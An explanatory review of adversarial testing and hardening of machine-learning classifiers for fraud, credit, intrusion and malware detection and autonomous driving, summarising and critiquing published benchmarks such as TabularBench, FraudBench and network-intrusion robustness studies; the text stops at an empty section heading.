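# Adversarial testing and hardening of machine-learning models in cybersecurity, autonomous driving and finance

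## What adversarial testing is and what it is applied to

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a machine-learning model fail. It differs from ordinary evaluation, in which developers measure a model on data they have set aside. Developers use it to find weaknesses so that they can strengthen the model, or the system around it, before someone else finds them. Early work concerned spam filters and image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the method to intrusion and malware detectors, self-driving vehicles, and models that score payments, vet loan applicants and place orders on financial markets.

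The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, point out that this figure rests on the assumption that the inputs a model receives in use have the same statistical properties as those it was trained on. A different camera can break that assumption, and an attacker breaks it on purpose by choosing inputs from whatever region the model handles worst.

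An average also weights each kind of input by how often it appeared in the test data, but an attacker doesn't have to follow those frequencies. Suppose a malware detector stops 99% of the malicious files in a test set but always misses files repackaged in one particular way. An attacker who discovers this can repackage every file that way.

### The basic terms

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that a change too small for a person to notice could make a neural network classify a picture differently. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described such changes as small but "intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from random noise. Given a model f and an input x that it classifies correctly, the tester looks for an altered input x*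 that f misclassifies, while keeping the size of the change, ‖x* − x‖, as small as possible. A common variant limits the size of the change and looks for the x* within that limit that most increases the model's error.

The definition also requires the true class to stay the same. If someone paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, a model that classifies it as a yield sign has made no mistake. Altered malware must still run and do its damage. Outside image recognition, keeping the true class matters more than hiding the change, since people don't inspect a program the way they look at a photograph. Testers call such rules feasibility constraints. In a loan application, for instance, the instalment has to match the loan amount. A test that changes the model's input numbers directly works in "feature space" and can break these rules without anyone noticing. A test that changes the program, network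 packet or road sign itself works in "problem space", where many of them hold automatically.

Evasion means getting a deployed model to classify a malicious input as harmless. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model's training data.

An attack result means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference. In a white-box test, the tester has full access to the model's parameters, which few real attackers have. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) still recommend white-box tests where possible, on the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on secrecy. They also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and judged the threat model at least partly inappropriate in more than half.

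In a black-box test, the tester sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model. Whether an attacker can make that many depends on the target. A malware author with a copy of a virus scanner can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon, while a thief with one stolen card may get three before the bank blocks it.

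An attacker without access can also use a transfer attack, which means building a substitute model, attacking it, and trying the result on the real target. Transfer attacks can work because different models tend to share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network were still hard for networks with other designs or other training data. It is less clear how well these attacks work. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Adversarial Robustness Testing* lists poor transfer between models among the limitations of such testing. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe, because an attack built on a better substitute might have succeeded.

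### Three kinds of system

A detector in cybersecurity takes a file, a network connection or a stretch of log data, turns it into a list of numbers and returns a score. If the score is above some threshold, the detector blocks the item or alerts analysts in a security operations centre. The adversary is a person or group with something to gain, who controls the malicious file or traffic, sees what gets through and tries again. The most serious failure is a missed intrusion. A flood of false alarms is nearly as serious, because analysts who spend their day on false alerts overlook real ones. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded 15,060 alerts in one week from a single tool in one company's network. Six detection rules produced all of them. The tool uses explicit rules rather than a learned model, but a learned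 model's alerts would join the same queue.

A textbook driving system is a chain of modules. Perception finds vehicles, pedestrians, lanes and signals in data from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of security research on driving systems, described this modular design as the industry norm and "end-to-end" networks, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one model, as demonstrations. That description is out of date. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a vice president of the robotaxi company Waymo objected to competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems, though the objection also serves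 Waymo's interests. Waymo's own design is a mixture of fast sensor fusion for real-time control and slower vision-language models that reason about unusual scenes, according to a company blog post (Waymo, 2026). The design matters to testers because a chain of modules gives them more places to see where an error began.

Adversarial testing of autonomous vehicles often involves no real attacker. Researchers have shown that tampering with a road sign can work as an attack, but many dangerous situations arise by accident, such as a child running out between parked cars or a lorry across the lane in low sun. These events are too rare to wait for, so developers use a search procedure to find them in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally describes an "adversary" that chooses disturbances in a simulated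 environment until the vehicle violates a safety property, such as never hitting a pedestrian. Each disturbance has a probability, so testers can look for any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the overall chance of failure. The probabilities also help engineers focus on likelier crashes, such as one that only requires another driver to brake late, over those that require five freak events at once.

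The most serious errors a driving system can make are missing an obstacle and detecting one that isn't there, provided the error affects how the vehicle moves. Shen and colleagues explain that it often doesn't, because the object may still be too far away to matter or later modules that track objects over time may compensate for the mistake. When the error does affect the vehicle's motion, the result can be fatal. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports on two American crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise assistance system drove into stationary vehicles, killing three people. No attacker was involved, and neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. Investigators emphasized the role of the drivers, one of them drunk and the other probably distracted, and Ford stresses that they found no equipment failure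 in BlueCruise.

Braking when nothing is in the way has so far done less harm. Owners of some Tesla cars complained of sudden slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle in front, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). The US road-safety regulator closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports around 300 complaints when the inquiry opened in 2022, then 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure, after Tesla had updated its software. The slowdowns are consistent with the software detecting an obstacle that wasn't there, but drivers' complaints cannot show what it detected.

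Financial models score records or place orders. A fraud model scores each payment using information such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's past behaviour. A fraudster with someone else's card can vary the size and timing of payments. A credit model estimates from an application whether the borrower will repay. The adversary may be an otherwise ordinary applicant who misstates their income or job history, an example given by the Turing Institute. A trading model places orders based on prices and other traders' orders. Its adversary is another market participant who places orders to move those prices, and who risks real money if someone accepts the orders.

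Accepted fraud eventually shows up in a bank's accounts, but a bank that turns down a good applicant never learns that the applicant would have repaid the loan. A test that counts only successful attacks misses these mistaken refusals, so a "hardened" model that refuses more honest people can look like an improvement. In trading, the main danger is that someone manipulates the signals a model uses, causing it to buy at too high a price or sell at too low a price. The model can repeat this mistake many times before a person steps in.

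### What rare events do to the score

Nearly all the events a detector processes are harmless, which makes some common statistics useless. For example, a detector might process 1,000,000 events, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious events (99% recall) and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Attackers then learn to evade it, and its recall falls to 20%.

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
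|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 990 | 200 |
| Missed attacks | 10 | 800 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| All alarms | 10,980 | 10,190 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9.0% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% |

Eighty times as many attacks get through, but accuracy changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. Analysts also see only about 7% fewer alarms, which a busy team could attribute to normal weekly variation.

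Arp and colleagues measured a milder version of this on real software, with no attacker involved. They trained two Android malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores, then repeated the experiment with malware that also came from Google's store. For one detector, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the model had partly learned to distinguish between the stores. One app in eleven was malicious, and accuracy would have fallen even less if malware had been rarer.

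The table's figures follow from Bayes' theorem. If a fraction p of events is malicious, r is the recall and q is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)q). When p is tiny, this share depends mainly on q. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small computer installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them touched by intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the problem among the primary drivers of alert fatigue. An adversarial test of such a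 detector should therefore measure how many attacks it still catches at a false-alarm rate that analysts can tolerate.

### From a failed test to a stronger system

Adversarial testing is a cycle that starts with a threat model. For example, the attacker might be a malware author who can rewrite his program but must keep it working, and who sees only whether the scanner blocked it. The testers attack within those limits and record the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the altered input achieves the attacker's goal. Then they work out why those attempts succeeded. People tend to rush this step, but it determines what the repair should be. A detector that has learned to recognise shops, for instance, needs different training data, because moving its alarm threshold will not fix the problem.

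The repair is called hardening. It may change the model, for example through adversarial training, in which developers train it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It may also change the system around the model, for example by adding a second sensor, a cap on repeated queries or a human check on large payments.

After hardening a model, developers retest it both on unaltered data (its clean performance), where hardening often reduces accuracy somewhat, and under attack (its robust performance). The second test needs a new attack, because repeating the old one shows only that the original weakness is fixed. An adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. In one study it cites, Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks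 to get around 13 published defences.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an industrial version of the cycle. A simulator puts the driving software into difficult situations, and a "critic" evaluates its performance and identifies improvements. In *The Waymo World Model*, Waymo (2026) describes billions of miles driven in virtual worlds, including scenes such as a vehicle coming the wrong way. The driver, simulator and critic all build on the same underlying AI model, which the company presents as a strength. However, a blind spot in that model could in principle carry over to all three, which is a reason to want outside tests as well.

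Evidence on whether adversarial testing and hardening work comes from several kinds of study. Laboratory tests on stored data are cheap and can cover thousands of attacks, but the data do not change in response to what the model does. Physical tests put altered signs and objects in front of real cameras and lidar. Closed-loop simulation lets the vehicle's actions change what happens next, but the results depend on the simulator's accuracy. Authorised tests of products in use cover the whole defended system, including parts that laboratory tests leave out. Retraining experiments compare a model before and after hardening. Mathematical proofs cover every possible change up to a stated limit, but an attacker may exceed that limit. Records of real attacks and crashes provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but include only what somebody noticed and reported. Surveys show how much firms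 say they test, and regulations show how much testing the law requires.

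## Laboratory tests on fraud and credit records

Fraud and credit models work on tables in which each row is a payment or loan application and each column is a field such as the amount, the merchant or the applicant's income. The best-known attack methods come from image recognition, where a tester can change every pixel slightly and still have a valid image. Changing every field of a loan application in the same way usually produces a record that couldn't exist.

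One difficulty is that changing a single field can change the correct decision. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. The applicant is now a worse risk, and the model would be right to refuse the loan. Categories are also a problem because developers usually turn a field such as card type into several columns, with a 1 in the column for the right type and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images can produce an impossible card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

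Some fields also depend on each other. A loan's monthly instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If a tester lowers the amount to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is invalid, because the instalment should now be $315.54. A real applicant would never run into this problem, because the lender's software calculates the instalment from the amount he picks.

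A real applicant can ask for less money or overstate his income, but he can't edit his record at the credit bureau. Someone paying with a stolen card has no control over the risk scores that the payment company computes internally. A realistic test has to respect such limits. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that proposed attacks on this type of model. In 33 of them, the attack left alone the fields that an attacker can't change, and in 28 it respected links between fields. Only 13 did both and also kept to basic rules such as valid ranges and categories.

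### Attacks that obey the rules

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested more than 200 models on five datasets, including loans and phishing addresses, and wrote out the rules for each dataset. The loan data have 28 fields and nine rules. Its Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) has two stages.

The first stage, CAPGD, uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each field affects the model's error. At each step, it changes the fields to raise the error, with a penalty for each broken rule, and then repairs the record. The second stage, MOEVA, is a slower evolutionary search used where CAPGD fails. It keeps a population of altered records and creates new ones from those that come closest to fooling the model with small changes and few broken rules. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on decision trees, which have no gradient.

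Simonetto and colleagues compared these results with those from image-style attacks, which ignore the rules. Among models with ordinary training, they found no relationship between the two sets of results. A lender that tested candidate models with an image-style attack could therefore pick one that does badly against manipulated applications that follow the rules.

### FraudBench

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, made this comparison their main subject. They used four public datasets:

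| Dataset | Records | Share that are fraud or default |
|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card payments) | 284,807 | 0.17% |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% |

They trained three kinds of model on each dataset: a small neural network, XGBoost (a large set of decision trees built one after another, common in banks), and an ensemble that averages the scores of the first two and a logistic regression.

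When fraud is rare, a model can miss frauds and still be highly accurate, so they scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. A bank that lowers its alarm threshold catches more fraud but usually raises more false alarms too, and the curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. Suppose two of ten payments are fraudulent and a model ranks them as the first and fourth most suspicious. Precision is 1/1 when the bank reaches the first fraud and 2/4 when it reaches the second. The average, 0.75, is roughly the area under the curve. If an attack pushes the second fraud down to tenth place, the score falls to 0.60.

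A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds in the data, which is about 0.20 for the loans and 0.002 for the card payments, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable.

The main experiment ran CAPGD against the neural network with a budget of 0.1, which for a numerical field means a tenth of a standard deviation. If loan amounts had a standard deviation of $9,000, for example, the attack could move an amount by up to $900. Without any rules, the network's score fell from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS, from 0.308 to 0.105 on Lending Club and from 0.626 to 0.005 on Sparkov. The Lending Club score after the attack is about as low as the measure can go at a 20% default rate, and means that the model ranked nearly every good loan as riskier than nearly every bad one. That model was already weak before the attack, since it scored 0.308 and guessing would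 score 0.20.

Hardly any of the altered records were valid. Zeng and colleagues then repeated the attack in two stricter forms. In the first, the algorithm repaired the record after every step, for example by overwriting the instalment with the value from the formula. In the second, it also left unchanged any field the attacker could not control. The table shows how many valid records changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs.

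| Dataset | No rules, invalid records filtered out afterwards | Rules kept at every step | Rules kept, attacker's fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The card payments are missing because their fields are anonymised and have no known rules to enforce. The attack changed no predictions there anyway.

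The filtered figures are very small because a gradient attack changes the loan amount and the instalment separately, and the two match only by chance. On IEEE-CIS, no altered record passed the filter, and the network's score after filtering was 0.433, the same as on unaltered data. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model had withstood the attack.

### Why the two datasets moved in opposite directions

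Taking fields away from an attacker made his job harder on IEEE-CIS, but on Lending Club the count rose. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of each model's information. The loan model relies heavily on fields the borrower fills in, while the payment model relies on fields the payment company controls.

On Lending Club, the 2,071.0 valid changes were 73% of all changed predictions, which puts the total at about 2,830. When the attacker could alter only his own fields and not the credit bureau's, the total was practically the same, but every record was now valid. The attack no longer produced records that broke other rules, such as an applicant with more open accounts than accounts in total. On IEEE-CIS, the same restriction reduced the total from about 198 to 4.

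The 4.3 figure depends on which fields Zeng and colleagues judged a fraudster could change. Many IEEE-CIS fields are opaque, and the team calls its list conservative. A fraudster who could influence more fields would probably do better.

The 2,832.3 figure is also easy to overinterpret because it counts changed predictions in both directions. It can include good loans that the model now flags as bad, which no borrower would try to bring about. Some of the changes also alter the loan itself. A borrower who actually asks for $9,500 instead of $10,000 takes on less debt, so a new prediction that he will repay may be right. Overstating his income would not change the true risk.

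Only six of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed included measures to preserve the true class of altered records. Kireev and colleagues, who wrote one of the other studies, argue that this is unnecessary because an attacker who gets what he wants with a valid record is a threat whatever the correct label is. Their argument is convincing for stolen cards, since the payment is fraudulent at any amount, but less so for loans, since a lender has little to fear from approving an application if the changes have made it safe.

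The test was too easy on the models in one respect, because the attack could never switch a category such as card brand, whereas a fraudster can use a different card. A budget of 0.1 can change a card encoded as 1 for Visa and 0 for Mastercard to 0.9 and 0.1, but the repair step then rounds it back to Visa.

### Which model looks best

Zeng and colleagues compared the three kinds of model using Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores. On IEEE-CIS without rules, the neural network did best at 0.109 and XGBoost worst at 0.037. After filtering, the order reversed, with XGBoost at 0.548 and the network at 0.432. Filtering removed so much of the attack that the second ranking is close to a ranking on ordinary data. On Lending Club, the ensemble narrowly overtook XGBoost after filtering, by 0.367 to 0.360. XGBoost stayed first on the other two datasets.

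Square Attack never ran with the rules built in, so neither ranking shows which model holds up best against valid attacks, which is what a bank would want to know. The scores also depend on the attack. On the card payments, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's yes-or-no decisions. HopSkipJump normally has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so they may have been much larger than Square Attack's.

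### What the defences achieved

Zeng and colleagues tried adversarial training and input clipping on the neural network and compared both with the ensemble. On the three datasets with rules, the attack had to produce valid records by changing only the fields the attacker controlled.

| Dataset | Unaltered data, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, input clipping | Attacked, ensemble |
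|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training was the network's best defence on all three datasets with rules. On Lending Club, the adversarially trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did on unaltered data. But the training examples came from CAPGD at the same budget as the test, so the hardened model was not tested against an attack it hadn't been trained on.

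Clipping limits every value to within three standard deviations of the average, so it was unlikely to stop an attack that moves values by a tenth of a standard deviation. It made no difference on Lending Club and worsened the score on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. A plausible reason for the worse scores is that an unusually large payment is a sign of fraud, and clipping hides how large it was.

The ensemble did best on the card payments and badly on the other datasets. The card result means little, because Zeng and colleagues tested on a fiftieth of each dataset, which left about ten frauds. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because CAPGD can't be applied directly to XGBoost, which is part of the ensemble, and Zeng and colleagues themselves treat this column as a comparison between models. Still, the results don't support the idea that combining different models gives protection by itself.

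### Transfer attacks and pretrained models

A fraudster without access to the bank's model can still try a transfer attack. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested this on the same card payments. They attacked a logistic regression with a single step along its gradient, which cut its recall from 0.92 to 0.56 but left its accuracy at 0.99. They then tested a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, on 36 of the altered frauds that the regression had missed. The forest missed 34 of them, a transfer rate of 94%.

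This figure is striking, but the sample was small, and both models had learned from the same dataset, which would help the attack to transfer. The larger problem is the size and kind of the changes. To protect customers, the publishers of the data replaced most fields with 28 statistical mixtures of the originals. The attack shifted each mixture by about 2.2, and nobody knows what a fraudster would have to do at the till to cause that. In FraudBench, much smaller shifts to the same data changed no predictions. These card models could be fragile or fairly sturdy, depending on which size of shift is closer to what a fraudster can cause.

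*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used the Lending Club data, where the fields and rules are known. A tabular foundation model has already been trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. A lender gives it up to 10,000 labelled loans as examples, called the context, and it classifies new applications without further training. One such model, TabPFNv2, caught 59.7% of bad loans on unaltered data, 22.4% under CAPGD and 9.0% under the full CAA attack. Under CAA, XGBoost caught 10.3%, and STG, a neural network that learns which fields to ignore, caught 52.6%.

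Transfer attacks worked very well or hardly at all, depending on the substitute model. TabPFNv2 caught only 9.9% of bad loans when Djilani and colleagues built the attack on a neural network called VIME, but 52.1% when they built it on STG. With VIME, the attacker would have gained almost nothing from access to the real model. Because results vary this much with the substitute, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

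The attack was also more effective when the attacker knew more about the context. Recall under attack was 46.0% when the attacker had a copy of TabPFNv2 and a tenth of the lender's example loans, 32.6% with a fresh sample from the same data, and 9.2% with the exact examples. Lenders who use these models therefore have good reason to keep their example loans private.

Djilani and colleagues also hardened TabPFNv2 by replacing some of the example loans with attacked versions that kept their correct labels. When they used CAA to create these versions, recall under CAA rose from 9.0% to 41.2%. Precision on unaltered data fell only from 33.9% to 33.4%, so the improvement didn't come from refusing many more good applicants. Adjusting the model's weights instead gave a recall under CAA of only 12.0%.

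They repeated the procedure with examples from the weaker CAPGD attack. The hardened model then caught 42.0% of bad loans under CAPGD but only 14.7% under CAA. Testing only with CAPGD, the attack used in training, would have shown a large improvement, most of which disappears under the stronger CAA. FraudBench's adversarial training has not been tested against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

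The effect of adversarial training also depends on the model. In TabularBench's loan tests, it raised recall under the CAA attack from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer, another neural network. STG, the most resistant model before adversarial training, became one of the worst after it, as its recall under CAA fell from 53.6% to 12.1% and its recall on unaltered loans also fell sharply.

### What a live system adds

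The datasets limit what these tests can establish. The card payments cover two days in 2013, and the Sparkov data is simulated. Zeng and colleagues also treat every record as independent of the others. None of these attacks would find the strategy of splitting one large theft into several ordinary-looking payments, because no single record would look suspicious.

These experiments limit how far an attacker can change a record, but they don't measure that limit in money. A change of a tenth of a standard deviation might cost an attacker nothing in one field and defeat the purpose of the fraud in another. Only one of the 53 studies in the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues measured success by what the bank lost. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) estimated a rise of about 5% in a loan portfolio's expected loss, but its rules covered only single fields. Card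 fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to an industry figure that Zeng and colleagues cite, and we can't tell from these experiments how much such attacks could add to it.

A bank's model is also only one of several controls. Simonetto and colleagues describe a system that computes extra fields unknown to the attacker and quarantines any record that breaks a rule. Banks can add spending limits, identity checks and human review, all of which could stop a payment that the model has passed. An attack that succeeds in the laboratory might therefore fail at a bank. But a fraudster might also succeed where the researchers failed, because he needs only one combination of card, merchant and amount that gets through, and he can try combinations that the researchers' budgets ruled out.

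## Laboratory tests on intrusion and malware detectors

Intrusion and malware detectors are harder to test than models that score loan applications. A manipulated loan application is still a row in a table, and software can recalculate its instalment, but a detector's inputs are measurements of network traffic or a program file. A network intrusion detector typically groups packets into flows, where a flow is one exchange between two machines, and computes features such as its duration, the number of packets and their average length. A malware detector might count how often each byte value occurs in a program file. An attacker can change these measurements only by changing the packets or the program.

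Suppose a network flow has 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, so its average packet is 500 bytes long. A feature-space attack calculates that an average of 520 would make the flow look harmless, and changes only that number. No real flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 520. The attacker could raise the average to 520 by sending an eleventh packet of 720 bytes, but the flow would then have more packets, more bytes and probably a longer duration, which may make it look suspicious again. The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a real object that produces the desired numbers, and it may have no solution.

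Some features are entirely outside the attacker's control. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that many of these features describe the replies of the machine under attack, such as how many packets it sends back and how quickly.

### Four conditions for a realistic attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) sets out four conditions for an attack on real objects. First, the attacker must be able to make the change. Attackers can pad or delay their own packets, for example, but can't shorten a server's replies. Second, the altered object must keep its behaviour, so that packets still arrive and malware still does its damage. Third, it must be plausible, with no obvious signs of tampering. Fourth, the change must survive preprocessing,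 the cleaning done before data reaches the model. An attack hidden in code that never runs will fail if the detector strips out such code.

Intrusion research often neglects whether altered traffic would still work as an attack. If an attacker changes the length field in a packet's header without changing the packet's actual length to match, the receiving machine discards it. A 2023 survey by He and colleagues, cited by elShehaby and Matrawy, found that existing attacks lacked a thorough check of whether the altered traffic was still malicious.

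### Three detectors under attack

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.2 million flows covering harmless smart-device traffic and 11 kinds of attack. It tests the detectors against two standard gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes the input in a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error, while PGD takes many small steps. The table shows accuracy, with the size of the change to the input given in standard deviations.

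| Attack | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest was the best model on unaltered traffic but by far the worst after a change of a hundredth of a standard deviation. It then scored no better than a detector that labelled every flow harmless, which would get 26.9% on this test set. A forest has no gradient, so Raj and colleagues tested it on examples built against the CNN, which should have been easier to classify correctly.

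They blame the way decision trees work. A tree checks whether a value is above a threshold, so a tiny change can move a flow from one side to the other. They recommend CNNs for use in real networks.

The results call for caution because the inputs included each flow's ID number and timestamp. If the staged attacks ran at set times, a forest could have reached 99.98% partly by learning those times. A small shift in the timestamp would then ruin its predictions, but an attacker can't fool a working detector that way. The model names are also misleading. The convolutional network (CNN) consists of six ordinary fully connected layers, without the small filters that a CNN normally slides along its input. The LSTM received each flow as a single step, although LSTMs are designed to read sequences.

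Raj and colleagues call the changes modest enough for an attacker to make, but concede that these attacks produce "broken network packet samples". Most of the altered traffic probably could not exist, so the experiment measures how sensitive three models are to changes in their inputs.

The damage also varied with the kind of intrusion. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by up to 78% for detection of scanning, in which an intruder looks for weak points. It fell by 0.04% for detection of password guessing under similar conditions.

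### Attacks that carry over to other models

In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale, with eight attacks, 15 models and 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, a merger of several older datasets. Alatawi built every attack against one neural network and then tried the altered flows on the other models. The study altered only malicious flows, an improvement on studies that also alter harmless traffic, but it again changed flow features rather than packets.

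PGD, FGSM and DeepFool transferred well, with median success rates between 82% and 88% across the models. The paper's abstract gives the average success rate over all eight methods as 0.41, but its results section gives 0.56. The recall figures support 0.56. Average recall was 0.87 on the test set's 230,879 ordinary attacks and fell to 0.67 when 205,224 altered attacks were included, which implies that the models missed about 56% of the altered attacks.

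By the same arithmetic, recall on altered flows is roughly 29% for the random forest and 75% for LightGBM, the most resistant of the 15 models. LightGBM also consists of decision trees with sharp thresholds, so the thresholds alone can't explain why the performance of Raj and colleagues' forest collapsed.

Combining models didn't help much. Alatawi built ensembles from the models that did best on ordinary traffic, and between 52% and 60% of altered flows still got past them. PGD succeeded 98% of the time. The combined models had all learned from the same features of the same flows, so they shared many weaknesses.

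Adversarial training did much better. An ensemble of LightGBM models trained on altered flows let through only 3% of them on average. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded, and the eighth, ZOO, succeeded 27% of the time. But, as in FraudBench, the models were tested on the same attacks they were trained on, and in this case the altered flows for both training and testing were built against the same neural network.

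Another of Alatawi's results suggests a possible explanation for the hardened model's performance. A separate classifier identified, with 97% accuracy, which of the eight methods had produced an altered flow, and it was almost perfect for four of them. The attack software evidently leaves recognisable traces in the numbers. The hardened ensemble may have learned to detect those traces, some of which may come from combinations of values that never occur in real traffic. An attacker who altered real packets wouldn't necessarily leave the same traces.

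### Whether a simpler model is safer

Adversarial training takes time and computing power. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy asked whether a well-chosen neural network design could protect intrusion detectors equally well. They tested about 2,200 configurations against gradient-based attacks with full access to each model, using a corrected version of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They varied the number of hidden layers (one to five), the number of input features (12 to 123) and the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input.

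Attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, and usually against those with more features. However, networks with 12 features were easier to fool than networks with 30 at some attack strengths, and they performed worse on ordinary traffic. The recommended design has one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU activation. It scored an F1 of 0.995 on unaltered traffic after eight seconds of training. Attacks limited to changes of half a standard deviation succeeded against it less than 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% for deep ReLU networks that had undergone adversarial training.

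That comparison favours the small model. The attack could change each feature by the same amount, so it could move a flow about twice as far in straight-line distance with 123 features as with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy also didn't include a small network with adversarial training in this comparison. The results can't show that a simple design replaces adversarial training, because the two together might work better than either alone.

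The proposed explanation for ReLU's advantage is more worrying. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, and its gradient there is also zero, so an attack that follows the gradient can stall. This effect, called gradient masking, makes a harmful change harder to find but doesn't remove it, and an attacker who doesn't use this model's gradient might still find it. All three attacks in the experiment used the gradient. Testing with a search that needs only the model's outputs, or with a transfer attack from a network with a different activation function, would show how much of the advantage is real.

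The altered flows also did not preserve the links between features. elShehaby and Matrawy leave realistic attacks to future work and say that gradient attacks are not very practical against real intrusion detectors. They defend the test as a worst case, arguing that a design that resists an attacker with full access should also resist a weaker one, but this does not follow when gradients are masked.

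### The case that evasion is impractical

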